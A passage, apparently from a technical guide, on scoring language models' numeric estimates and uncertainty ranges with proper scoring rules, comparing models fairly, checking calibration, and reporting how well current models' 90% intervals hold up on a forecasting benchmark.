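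The log score looks only at the density the model gave to the reference value:

$$\text{log score}=-\ln f(y).$$

Suppose three models all centre their answers on 100 but state different standard deviations. With a reference value of 104, their scores are:

| Stated distribution | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 100, standard deviation 1 | 3.44 | 8.92 |
| Mean 100, standard deviation 5 | **2.38** | **2.85** |
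| Mean 100, standard deviation 20 | 4.99 | 3.93 |
| Point answer of 100 | 4.00 | Infinite |

Both rules rank the report with a standard deviation of 5 first, but they order the overconfident report, with a standard deviation of 1, and the vague one, with 20, differently. CRPS ranks the overconfident report second and the vague one below even the bare point answer, while the log score ranks the vague report well ahead of the overconfident one.

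CRPS also penalizes overconfidence, but the error has to be larger before the ranking changes. The vague report scores better than the overconfident one once the reference value is more than about 2.5 away from 100 under the log score, and more than about 5.9 away under CRPS. If the reference value had been 107, the overconfident report would have had a CRPS of 6.44 and the vague one 5.64.

### When each ranking is the right one

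The CRPS ranking suits a user who needs to know whether the value exceeds some threshold but can't say in advance which. With a reference value of 104, the overconfident report gives nearly certain, correct answers for thresholds of 80, 90, 110 and 120. It misleads the user only for thresholds between 100 and 104. The vague report assigns a 16% chance to values above 120 and the same chance to values below 80, so it could lead the user to take costly precautions against both.

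The log-score ranking suits a user who relies on the probabilities of unlikely values. The overconfident report puts the chance of a value above 104 at about 1 in 30,000, while the vague report puts it at 42%. An insurer who set a premium from the overconfident report could go bankrupt. The ranking also suits a researcher who multiplies probabilities from several pieces of evidence, because one factor near zero can make the whole product close to zero.

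Bracher and colleagues describe a similar conflict between the log score and the WIS for two forecasts that were both much too low. One had a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the other a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The observed count was 190. The log score was slightly better for the wider forecast (9.37 against 9.69) because it gave the observed count a higher probability. The WIS was better for the other (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles were closer to the observed count. If the count were hospital beds needed, a hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under the wider forecast and 128 under the other, which would have left ten fewer patients without a bed.

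In the flu contest, two of the 26 models did well on CRPS and the WIS but exceptionally badly on the log score. Their central estimates were fairly accurate, but they gave too little probability to extreme outcomes. The same three models were best on every score, and the choice of score mattered most for models with a specific fault like this one.

Statisticians have argued about whether a forecast deserves credit for probability close to the true value. Gneiting and Raftery quote José Bernardo's 1979 view that only the probability a scientist attaches to a small interval around the truth should count, which makes the log score essentially the only proper choice. They call this view debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for rules that account for distance. Distance should count for most numeric claims by language models, because if the truth is 103, an answer of 104 is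 more useful than 400. This makes CRPS or the WIS the better default. But *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to forecasting software, warns that CRPS can be quite lenient towards extreme errors, so users who could be badly hurt by one such error also need the log score.

No proper score can fully check the tails of a distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, under weak conditions, a distribution with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the true distribution's. An evaluator who cares about one-in-a-thousand values needs to test their stated probabilities directly, with enough questions to observe some of those values.

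### Practical problems with the log score

The log score needs a density at every possible reference value, which a list of quantiles doesn't provide. A program can interpolate between the stated quantiles, but beyond the outermost ones it has to assume the distribution's shape. Bracher and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving 98% intervals for over 50 US states and territories would have about one observation a week fall outside them. With the five-quantile prompt, 10% of reference values should fall outside the outer pair if the model is calibrated. These values receive the heaviest penalties, so the evaluator's assumption about the tails could largely determine the average score.

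A density of zero gives an infinite penalty, so one such answer makes any average infinite. Organisers of the flu contest replaced scores worse than 10 with exactly 10, which makes the rule improper. A forecaster who gives an outcome a probability below $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000, receives the same penalty if that outcome occurs as one who rules it out completely. The forecaster can therefore move that small probability to more likely outcomes without increasing the penalty.

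Until the 2018–19 season, the contest also used a log score with a tolerance, which counted the probability of nearby outcomes along with that of the observed one. Suppose a forecaster believes that a count will be either 10 or 12, each equally likely, and the tolerance is 1 in either direction. Reporting those beliefs gives a log score of 0.69, but putting all the probability on 11, which the forecaster considers impossible, gives a perfect score of 0 whether the count is 10 or 12.

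Rounded reference values create another loophole. If a statistical office publishes inflation to one decimal place, a forecaster can concentrate probability in narrow spikes at 5.5, 5.6, 5.7 and so on. Spikes a thousandth as wide as the gap between them raise the density at the published value about a thousandfold, which improves the log score by 6.9 without any better knowledge of inflation. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting challenge. A program can close the loophole by scoring the total probability between 5.55 and 5.65 when the published figure is 5.6, or by using CRPS, which isn't affected by such spikes.

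### Scoring on a log scale

CRPS and interval scores have the same unit as the quantity being estimated, so large quantities dominate an average. Suppose a model estimates the populations of a town of 20,000 and a country of 200 million, each with a standard deviation of 10%. If it reports a normal distribution that matches its uncertainty, its expected CRPS is $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, which is about 1,100 for the town and 11 million for the country, so the town's score barely affects the average of the two.

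*Log-scale scoring* solves this by taking the logarithm of the answer and the reference value before applying the score. It differs from the log score, which takes the logarithm of a density. On the log scale, both questions above have an expected CRPS of about 0.056. For a point answer, log-scale CRPS is the log error from the previous section.

The score stays proper because the transformation only changes the quantity being predicted, from a population to its logarithm. A model that honestly states its distribution for the population has also done so for the logarithm. Quantiles are easy to transform because the logarithm of a quantity's 95% quantile is the 95% quantile of the quantity's logarithm. The interval from 98 to 106 has a width of $\ln(106/98)\approx 0.078$ on the log scale, which means its upper end is about 8% above its lower end.

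*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) compared natural-scale and log-scale scores for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations. On the natural scale, a forecast ten times as large had a weighted interval score about seven times as large. On the log scale, scores were much more even and tended to be slightly worse for small counts. The ranking of the seven models changed noticeably, although the organisers' recommended combined forecast stayed first. One model improved because its overshoots at high case numbers counted for less.

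Equal weight isn't always desirable. Bracher and colleagues argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should receive a larger penalty than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, although both are wrong by a factor of two. That makes sense if the score is meant to reflect the number of people affected. The log scale is more suitable for testing what a model knows about many countries, because the model's knowledge of Chad's exports should count as much as its knowledge of Germany's.

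This method fails on zeros, as log error does. The interval from 0 to 200 has infinite width on the log scale, even if the reference value is 104. Adding a constant $a$ to every number before taking logs makes the width finite, but the width then depends on the constant. It is 5.3 with $a = 1$ and 12.2 with $a = 0.001$. As a rule of thumb, Bosse and colleagues consider the effect of the constant small for values above $5a$ and negligible above $50a$. In their data, a constant of 0.001 gave the smallest locations the most weight, while a very large one restored the weights of the natural scale.

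For quantities that can't be zero, such as a country's population, the prompt can require a lower bound above zero. Quantities that can be zero or negative, such as monthly job growth, are easier to score on their natural scale and report separately.

The logarithm has to be taken before scoring, because taking the logarithm of the score isn't proper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, the forecast that scored best under that rule had a spread of 0.9 when the true spread was 1, so the rule rewarded overconfidence.

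Dividing an interval score by the reference value to make large and small quantities comparable isn't proper either. Like percentage error, it gives more weight to cases in which the value turns out small. For the lognormal belief above, the best 90% interval under that rule would run from 34 to 177 instead of 44 to 228. It would contain the true value only 86% of the time, and most of the misses would be values above it.

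Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, offer another way to stop uncertain questions from dominating. Their *scaled CRPS*, with lower values better, is

$$\frac{E|X-y|}{E|X-X'|}+\tfrac12\ln E|X-X'|.$$

Changing the unit shifts this score by the same amount for every model, so the gaps between models stay the same. The score also works for negative quantities. In the comparison with a reference value of 104, the overconfident report scores 3.61, the middle one 1.79 and the vague one 2.28, the same order as under the log score. However, Bosse and colleagues point out that a scaled CRPS lacks the simple interpretation that CRPS has as a distance from the truth.

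The log score needs no adjustment, because moving from the natural scale to the log scale changes every model's score on a question by the same amount, $-\ln y$. The differences between models therefore stay the same.

### Scores that reward the wrong interval

Coverage alone is a simpler score for intervals, but it is unreliable. As the first section showed, a model can reach 80% coverage with a mixture of enormous and absurd intervals. Coverage can mislead even when forecasters are sincere. Bracher and colleagues compared two flu models whose intervals had similar average widths. One model's 80% intervals contained 88% of the observations, and the other's contained all of them. The first model's coverage was closer to 80%, but its WIS was worse, at 0.35 against 0.25 percentage points, because its forecasts were further from the observations.

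For small whole numbers, exact coverage may be impossible. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of a count that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Four intervals, from "1 to 2" to "0 to 3", are valid equal-tailed 80% intervals, and their true coverage ranges from 80% to 100%. All four have an expected interval score of 3. A model whose 80% intervals have 90% coverage on such questions may therefore be stating its uncertainty correctly.

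The air-pressure forecasts described earlier show that correcting coverage and improving the score can require different changes. Gneiting and Raftery had to multiply the spread by 2.11 for the 90% intervals to reach 90% coverage, but a factor of 1.72 gave the best interval score. They applied the same factor to every forecast, although some needed much more widening than others. Raising it from 1.72 to 2.11 worsened the score because the extra width added more to the score than the reduction in penalties took away.

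Adding a fixed penalty for any miss to the width looks more sensible than using coverage alone. If the penalty is $M$, the expected score is the width plus $M$ times the probability of a miss. Its derivative with respect to the upper bound is $1-Mf(u)$, so the best bounds lie where the density equals $1/M$. The nominal level appears nowhere in this condition. With a penalty of 20 and bell-curve beliefs centred on 100, the best reports are:

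| Model's standard deviation | Honest 90% interval | Best report under the fixed penalty | Chance of containing the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4 to 101.6 | 98.0 to 102.0 | 96% |
| 5 | 91.8 to 108.2 | 95.2 to 104.8 | 67% |
| 10 | 83.6 to 116.4 | 100 to 100 | 0% |

The more uncertain the model is, the less honest its best-scoring interval becomes. With a standard deviation of 10, the density never reaches 1/20, so widening the interval always adds more to the width penalty than it removes from the expected penalty for missing, and the best interval is a single point. In 1993, Casella, Hwang and Robert discussed a loss function of this kind that ranked such a collapsing interval above a standard textbook one. They concluded that the loss function was at fault, and Gneiting and Raftery agree. A fixed penalty for missing also ignores how far the interval is from the truth, so if the truth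 is 104, the intervals from 99 to 101 and from 9 to 11 get the same score.

Improvised scores for distributions tend to reward overconfidence too. One criterion from the statistical literature adds the forecast's variance to its squared error, so a model can lower its penalty by stating a variance of zero, regardless of its actual uncertainty.

Averaging the errors of repeated samples has the same effect. This average is the first term of the CRPS formula, $E|X-y|$, without the correction for spread. A model scores best on it by giving its median every time. If an evaluator samples ten answers and reports their average error, a model whose samples reflect its uncertainty will look worse than one that repeats its median.

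### Which score to use

For positive quantities of very different sizes, evaluators can apply every score in this table except the log score on the log scale.

| Form of answer | Main score | Condition for a fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Point answer | Absolute error | The prompt asks for the median |
| One interval | Interval score | All models use the same nominal level and equal tails |
| Several quantiles | WIS, or the average quantile score | All models state the same levels |
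| Distribution with a formula | CRPS, plus the log score if tail probabilities matter | The program scores rounded values as ranges when it uses the log score |
| Repeated samples | CRPS from distances between samples | All models get the same number of samples and the same correction for spread |
| Token probabilities for every possible number | CRPS, plus the log score if tail probabilities matter | The probabilities cover complete numbers and add up to 1 |

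## Combining scores across questions and comparing models

An evaluator has to combine hundreds of scores into a summary and decide whether the gap between two models could be due to chance. Weather and epidemic forecasters have done this for years, and most of their methods also work for language models.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reviews its own forecasts every year. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) report average errors, biases and CRPS, and check whether the spread of the forecasts matches their errors. They also track the share of temperature forecasts that miss badly, with a CRPS above 5 degrees, which fell from about 7% to 3% over 20 years. Their usual baselines are *persistence*, which assumes that the current weather will continue, and *climatology*, the distribution of past weather.

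Weather centres around the world exchange similar figures every month. Under the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Guideline on the exchange and use of EPS verification results* (2024), each centre tests its complete system the way it would advise users to run it, but without later statistical corrections.

The FluSight project collects forecasts of US flu hospital admissions from many research groups. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* reports the weighted interval score (WIS), the absolute error and the coverage of 50% and 95% intervals. It also divides each WIS by that of the combined forecast FluSight already uses, which compares new methods with the current one rather than with a naive guess.

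### Keeping large numbers from dominating

FluSight's combined forecast had a total WIS of 197,834 in the 2023–24 season and 554,066 in 2024–25, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*. The WIS grows with the number of hospital admissions, so the nearly threefold increase doesn't mean the forecast got that much worse. A total over both seasons would mostly reflect the second. Dividing each model's WIS by the combined forecast's makes the seasons easier to compare. The paper's own model, Influpaint, scored 6% lower than the combined forecast in the first season and 19% lower in the second.

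Numeric claims by language models differ in size far more than flu seasons do. Suppose two models and a baseline receive these CRPS values:

| Question | Reference value | Model A | Model B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's population | 200 million | 12 million | 8 million | 100 million |
| Hospital beds in a city | 4,000 | 200 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Births per woman | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

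Model B has the better average, 2.7 million against 4.0 million. It would still have the better average if its scores on the other two questions were ten times worse.

Scoring on a log scale reverses the result. For narrow distributions, the log-scale score is roughly the raw score divided by the reference value, so A averages about 0.04 and B about 0.09. In Bosse and colleagues' COVID-19 data, log-scale scores for forecasts of 10 cases and 100,000 cases differed only by a factor of about two. But a log scale doesn't adjust for difficulty. Fertility rates vary much less between countries than exports do, so even an uninformed guess about fertility has a small log error, and questions about exports will dominate the average.

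Dividing a model's score by the baseline's adjusts for size and difficulty, and it works for quantities that can be negative. Model A's ratios are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.10, and B's are 0.08, 0.30 and 0.40. However, the result depends on the baseline.

Ranks have no units. Model A ranks first on two of the three questions, but ranks don't show how much better one model did than another, and they can change when another model is added to the comparison. They also reward tactical answers. If a rival answers 100 and a model answers 110, its median, the model has the smaller absolute error only when the truth exceeds 105. Answering 101 instead lowers that threshold to 100.5.

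The log scale and the baseline work well together. *A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention′s FluSight* uses both to judge forecasts of hospital admissions.

### Skill scores

A *skill score* is the improvement of a score over that of a simple baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 1-\frac{\text{model's average score}}{\text{baseline's average score}}.$$

A perfect model has a skill of 1, a model that matches the baseline has 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. A sample table in the Japanese guideline lists a CRPS of 26.1 for a set of five-day forecasts and 36.7 for a single forecast from the same system, so the set has a skill of 0.29 relative to the single forecast.

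Lindgren (2026) shows in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* that the average of a proper score is still proper. Dividing by the baseline's score can break this property, because that score also depends on the true value. Suppose a model believes a value is equally likely to be 110 or 150, and the baseline is a point answer of 100. The baseline scores 10 if the value is 110 and 50 if it is 150, so dividing by its score gives the first case five times as much weight. If the model honestly reports 50% on each value, its expected skill is 40%. If it instead reports 83% on 110 and 17% on 150, its expected skill rises to 67%.

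*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the general result that if an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best report is the forecaster's true belief multiplied by the same weight and rescaled to add up to 1.

The distortion almost disappears if the evaluator averages the scores before dividing. Suppose the question above is one of 100, and the baseline's scores on the other 99 add up to 2,970. The baseline's total is then 2,980 or 3,020, depending on the outcome, and the best report puts 50.3% on 110. Bosse and colleagues note that skill scores are, strictly speaking, improper, but that forecasters consider them largely unproblematic.

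ECMWF also pools scores before dividing in the AI Weather Quest, its contest for AI forecasts several weeks ahead. According to its *Evaluation System*, ECMWF calculates the skill for a 13-week period from the scores at every place and week, rather than averaging the weekly skill scores. Another drawback of averaging ratios is that a question's ratio can be enormous if the baseline is almost exactly right on that question.

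If the questions use different units, pooling raw scores would let the populations dominate again. An evaluator can instead pool log-scale scores, or calculate one skill score for each kind of quantity and average the skill scores.

### Choosing a baseline

*Forecast verification*, a guide by the international working group JWGFVR, describes the usual reference as an unskilled forecast, such as chance, persistence or climatology. For a question about a country's fertility rate, the equivalent of climatology is the distribution of rates across all other countries, and the equivalent of persistence is the previous year's figure, with a spread based on past yearly changes.

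A model's skill can look excellent or poor depending on the baseline. Suppose its average log-scale score is 0.06. If the baseline is the distribution across countries, which scores 0.60, the model's skill is 90%. If the baseline is last year's figures, which score 0.05, its skill is −20%, and a user would do better to copy those figures. Reporting both values shows that the model contains a lot of information about countries but adds nothing to last year's figures.

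A complex method can do worse than a simple baseline. *Assessing Probabilistic Forecasts of Continuous Weather Variables* (Gneiting, 2004) compared two-hour forecasts of wind speed at a site on the Oregon–Washington border. In November 2003, a standard statistical method had an average error of 1.53 metres per second, while persistence, which predicts that the wind speed will stay the same, had 1.51. Gneiting's own method, which also used measurements from nearby sites, had 1.37.

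A baseline can also become easier or harder to beat over time. Haiden and colleagues found that ECMWF's six-day forecasts reached record low errors in both hemispheres, while the error of persistence rose in the north and fell slightly in the south. Skill relative to persistence would therefore have changed partly because of the weather. To separate the weather's effect from changes in its forecasting system, ECMWF also compares its forecasts with ERA5's, which come from an older system that it keeps fixed. It turns each ERA5 forecast into a bell curve, using the average and spread of ERA5's errors over the previous 30 days.

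Evaluators of language models could do the same with an older model whose weights they can keep. If a new model and the old one both score better on this year's questions than on earlier ones, the questions have probably become easier. A baseline can also use real data, as OPENESTIMATE's does with five sampled records (see the next section).

### When a model declines to answer

Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and two models with the same knowledge would each score 0.1 on every easy question and 0.6 on every hard one. One model answers everything and averages 0.30. The other declines the hard questions and averages 0.10 if the evaluator counts only its answers. Epoch AI found such different refusal rates among models on SimpleQA Verified that comparing only their answers would grade them on very different sets of questions.

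The AI Weather Quest discourages selective entries by removing a model from the leaderboard for the 13-week period if it misses a week. A computer failure could also cause a missed week, so the organisers let teams email missing forecasts, according to ECMWF's *AI WQ Advisory Board mtg 6 Summary of results* (2026).

Bosse and colleagues included models that had submitted forecasts on at least 46 dates over 92 weeks. For each pair of models, they used only the forecasts that both had made and divided one model's score by the other's. A model's *relative skill* is the geometric mean of its ratios with all the models, so an average model gets 1 and lower values are better. A model can't gain by skipping questions that are hard for everyone, but one that knows little about Chad can still gain by skipping questions about Chad, because the ratios leave out any question it skips.

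For language models, a better solution is to replace each refusal with a baseline distribution and score that. If the baseline scores 0.8 on the hard questions above, the model that declined them averages 0.38 and ranks below the one that answered. Declining then has the same effect as stating the baseline distribution, so if the score is proper, a model can't expect to do better by declining than by reporting its beliefs.

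A model can still gain by declining if the baseline contains information that the model lacks. A model that declines every question shouldn't receive credit for last year's figures, so the replacement for a declined answer should be a weak baseline, such as the distribution across countries. A badly overconfident model can also score better by declining, but users are then better off without its answer. The same baseline can replace unparseable replies.

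### Recognising overconfidence, vagueness and bias

A model can get a poor average score because its intervals are too narrow or too wide, or because its answers are mostly too high or mostly too low. The simplest check is to compare the intervals' actual coverage with their nominal coverage at several levels. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* makes this comparison at 11 levels. The researchers first removed forecasts made around data points that later releases revised by more than 5%, so that faulty reference values wouldn't cause false misses.

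A histogram of where the reference values fall gives more detail. The five-quantile prompt from an earlier section divides the possible values into six ranges. A program finds which range contains each question's reference value, then calculates the share of questions in each range. The table below gives the expected shares for models whose beliefs follow a bell curve. The overconfident model states half the correct standard deviation, the vague model states double the correct standard deviation, and the biased model places its whole distribution one standard deviation too high.

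| Model | Below 5% quantile | 5–25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75–95% | Above 95% quantile | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 5% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| Overconfident | 21% | 16% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 21% | 26% | 59% |
| Vague | 0% | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 0% | 82% | 100% |
| Biased upwards | 26% | 37% | 21% | 11% | 4% | 0% | 33% | 74% |

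When a model is overconfident, too many reference values fall at both ends, and when it is too vague, too many fall in the middle. When a model answers too high, too many fall in the low ranges. Its coverage is also too low, so an evaluator who looked only at coverage could mistake the bias for overconfidence and widen the intervals instead of moving them down.

If the model states a full distribution for each question, the program can instead record the probability the model assigned to values below the reference value, and plot these probabilities in a histogram with ten equal bins. Gneiting notes that the histogram is flat exactly when intervals at every level have the correct coverage.

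Real forecasts can have distributions that are about right in the middle but too thin in the tails, as the FluSight combined forecast did in 2024–25. Its 50% intervals contained 50% of the outcomes, but its 90% intervals contained only 76%. The *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests that most flu models have this problem with their extreme quantiles.

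Forecasters use a *reliability table* to compare the probabilities they gave an event with how often it occurred. The sample in the Japanese guideline covers one-day forecasts of unusually high air pressure in October 2003, each made by running a weather model 25 times. When 12 of the 25 runs (48%) predicted the event, it occurred 25% of the time. When 18 runs (72%) predicted it, it occurred 55% of the time, so the system overstated the chance of high pressure in both cases. Evaluators can make the same table for a language model by asking it for the probability that a value exceeds a threshold.

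As the first section showed, faults that cancel each other can still produce a flat histogram. Haiden and colleagues also check whether forecasts with a wider spread have larger errors. They sort the forecasts by spread, divide them into groups of equal size and compare each group's average spread with its average error. A model that gives equally wide intervals for familiar and obscure countries would fail this test even if its overall coverage were perfect.

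### Splitting a score into calibration and information

Two models can have the same average score for different reasons. To separate the reasons, an evaluator can write the average score as

$$\text{score} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{miscalibration} - \text{information}.$$

*Uncertainty* is the average score of a forecaster who gives the distribution of all the reference values as the answer to every question. To find the other two terms, the evaluator shifts and stretches the model's stated distributions until they are calibrated, then scores them again. The improvement in score is the *miscalibration*. The adjusted distributions' advantage over the forecaster who always gives the same answer is the *information*. Hans Hersbach published a related split of the CRPS in 2000, and ECMWF still follows his paper when it calculates the score.

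Suppose the reference values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40, which gives an uncertainty of 22.57. Three well-informed models would have errors with a standard deviation of 10 after correction. A fourth model has errors with a standard deviation of 14.8 but states its uncertainty correctly.

| Model | Average CRPS | Miscalibration | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed, states half the correct spread | 6.10 | 0.46 | 16.93 |
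| Well informed, states twice the correct spread | 6.56 | 0.92 | 16.93 |
| Well informed, always 10 too high | 8.35 | 2.71 | 16.93 |
| Less informed, calibrated | 8.35 | 0 | 14.22 |

The last two models have the same CRPS, but subtracting 10 from every answer would bring the biased model's score down to 5.64. No such correction would help the less informed model, which needs better knowledge. The evaluator should fit the correction on separate questions, because fitting it on the questions being scored also removes some chance errors and so overstates the miscalibration.

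### Deciding whether one model is better

Some questions are hard for every model, and the luck of which questions a benchmark includes can swamp the difference between two models. Lindgren therefore recommends comparing the models' scores question by question, which removes most of the variation in difficulty. The procedure is:

1. Score both models on the same questions, filling in refusals as described above. If each model answers a question several times, average its scores on that question first.
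2. Subtract model B's score from model A's on each question.
3. Average the differences within each group of questions that share a source.
4. Calculate the mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$ of the $G$ group averages. The 95% confidence interval is $\bar d \pm t\,s/\sqrt{G}$, where $t$ is about 2 for large $G$ and 2.36 for eight groups.

The third step matters because questions from one source aren't independent. A model that has memorised a yearbook will do well on all the questions from it. Flu forecasts for different places in the same week also go wrong together. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, the combined forecast's one-week-ahead 95% intervals contained only 29% of the outcomes across US states and territories in one week of November 2022, and all of them in its best week. Counting the November misses as dozens of separate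 failures would greatly overstate the evidence.

Suppose a benchmark takes five questions from each of eight yearbooks. These are two models' average log-scale WIS values:

| Yearbook | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 0.21 | 0.30 | −0.09 |
| Health | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| Prisons | 0.34 | 0.32 | +0.02 |
| Schools | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| Energy | 0.26 | 0.27 | −0.01 |
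| Prices | 0.18 | 0.15 | +0.03 |
| Farming | 0.30 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Transport | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Average | 0.220 | 0.265 | −0.045 |

If the baseline averages 0.50, model A has a skill of 56% and model B has a skill of 47%. The confidence interval depends on the method. For example, suppose each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across the 40 questions, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.08.

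| Method | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two separate averages | 0.034 | −0.112 to 0.022 |
| Treat the 40 paired differences as independent | 0.013 | −0.071 to −0.019 |
| Use the eight yearbook averages | 0.020 | −0.093 to 0.003 |

Pairing makes the interval much narrower, but treating the questions as independent makes it too narrow. The correct interval just includes zero, so model A is probably better, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Even an unlimited number of additional questions from the same yearbooks would only reduce the standard error from 0.020 to about 0.018. Adding eight similar yearbooks would reduce it to 0.014.

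If the groups differ in size, the evaluator can use a *bootstrap* instead. A program draws as many whole groups as there were originally, at random and allowing repeats, then recalculates the average difference. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the confidence interval, which tends to be too narrow when there are only a few groups. Questions can also share a country or an indicator, so it is worth calculating the interval for each grouping and reporting the widest.

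Forecasts of successive months need a similar adjustment, because one unexpected event can increase the errors of several in a row. Economists use the *Diebold–Mariano test*, which divides the average difference by a standard error that allows for correlation between neighbouring periods. Gneiting used a simpler check on the wind forecasts, comparing the methods month by month. The new method had a lower root-mean-square error than the standard one in all seven months. If the methods were equally good and the months independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 128. In the yearbook example, model A wins in six of eight groups, but luck would produce at least six wins 14% of the time.

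A leaderboard with 15 models has 105 pairs. Even if all the models were equally good, about five of those pairs would show a "significant" difference at the 95% level. An evaluator interested in a particular comparison should name it before seeing the results.

### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists over the lack of a warning before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people; the scientists were acquitted on appeal in a case that ended in 2015. If people check forecasts only after extreme events, always predicting calamity becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*.

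They demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each drawn from a bell curve whose centre changes every time. One forecaster knows the centre, another always gives the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" knows the centre but adds 2.5 to it. The last column of the table is explained below.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
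|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the centre | **0.46** | 0.96 | **0.018** |
| Same forecast every time | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | **0.79** | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. Those outcomes were high partly through luck. When the outcome is 2, the informed forecaster's centre averages 0.67 and the extremist's averages 3.17, which is slightly closer. The extremist's advantage shrinks when outcomes are highly predictable, because luck then has little effect on which ones are extreme.

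The same problem arises when language models answer questions about settled facts, except that the uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance rather than from chance. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on countries' inflation rates and reports separate results for the ten countries with the highest rates. A model that is unsure of those rates will sensibly give estimates closer to the average, so it will appear to underestimate high inflation even if it is calibrated. Reporting results for the low-inflation countries as well doesn't solve the problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation.

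Evaluators can safely group questions by anything known before the answer, such as the region or the year. Lerch and colleagues explain that grouping by the forecast itself is also sound. For example, among countries where a calibrated model's median forecast for inflation is above 50%, about half of the true rates should lie above the model's medians.

To emphasise high values without encouraging exaggeration, an evaluator can use the *threshold-weighted CRPS*, which counts only the thresholds in the range of interest, here above 1.64. Because it still includes every question, it penalises a model for predicting an extreme value when the actual value is ordinary. In the last column of the table, this restores the correct order, with the extremist far behind.

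## How well current models' stated ranges hold up

When a language model states a range for a number, the range is usually too narrow. Researchers have found this with forecasts, rough estimates and unpublished statistics, in models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6 Astra. How far the ranges fall short varies widely. In one test, the best model's 90% intervals contained 79% of the reference values, while in another, a model's 95% intervals contained 9%. Differences between models explain only part of that gap, because the questions and the prompt's wording also matter.

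### Forecasts with 90% intervals

In April 2026, Qin and Andriushchenko published QuantSightBench, the set of 1,000 forecasting questions from news articles mentioned earlier. They asked 11 models for 90% intervals on questions with answers that emerged between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025. None of them reached 90% coverage. Eight of the results were:

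| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, a coverage of 79% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's shortfall of 10.9 points is more than eight times that, too large to be due to chance. The gaps between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 (2.7 points) and between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 (0.7 points) could be. The true standard error is probably a little larger, because several questions can depend on the same event. GPT-5.4's unrounded coverage is 75.33%, which no whole number of hits out of 1,000 can produce, so either some replies are missing or the figure averages several runs.

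Qin and Andriushchenko tried to remove questions that a model could answer by recall, but two of their three published examples weren't really forecasts, because their answers were settled before the test period began. One is the climate finance question described earlier, for which negotiators had fixed the $300 billion figure in November 2024. The other asks how many deaths officials had confirmed by October 2025 in the June 2025 crash of Air India flight 171. Officials had put the toll at 260 by July.

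Three examples are too few to show how common such questions are. These questions probably raise coverage, since a model that finds the published figure should rarely give a range that excludes it. If a fifth of the questions were like this and a model covered 98% of them, an overall coverage of 79% would mean only 74% on the real forecasts. Faulty reference values would lower coverage, but about 12% of them would have to be wrong for a calibrated model's coverage to fall to 79%.

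### Why large quantities do worse

For most of the models, the stated ranges contained more than 80% of the reference values between 1 and 10. For reference values above 100,000, most models' ranges contained less than 65%, and several models' ranges contained less than half. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble judging scale.

Part of this pattern may come from the forecaster's dilemma, because the questions were grouped by reference value. The effect is probably modest, since the groups differ by factors of ten or more and most forecasts miss by less than that.

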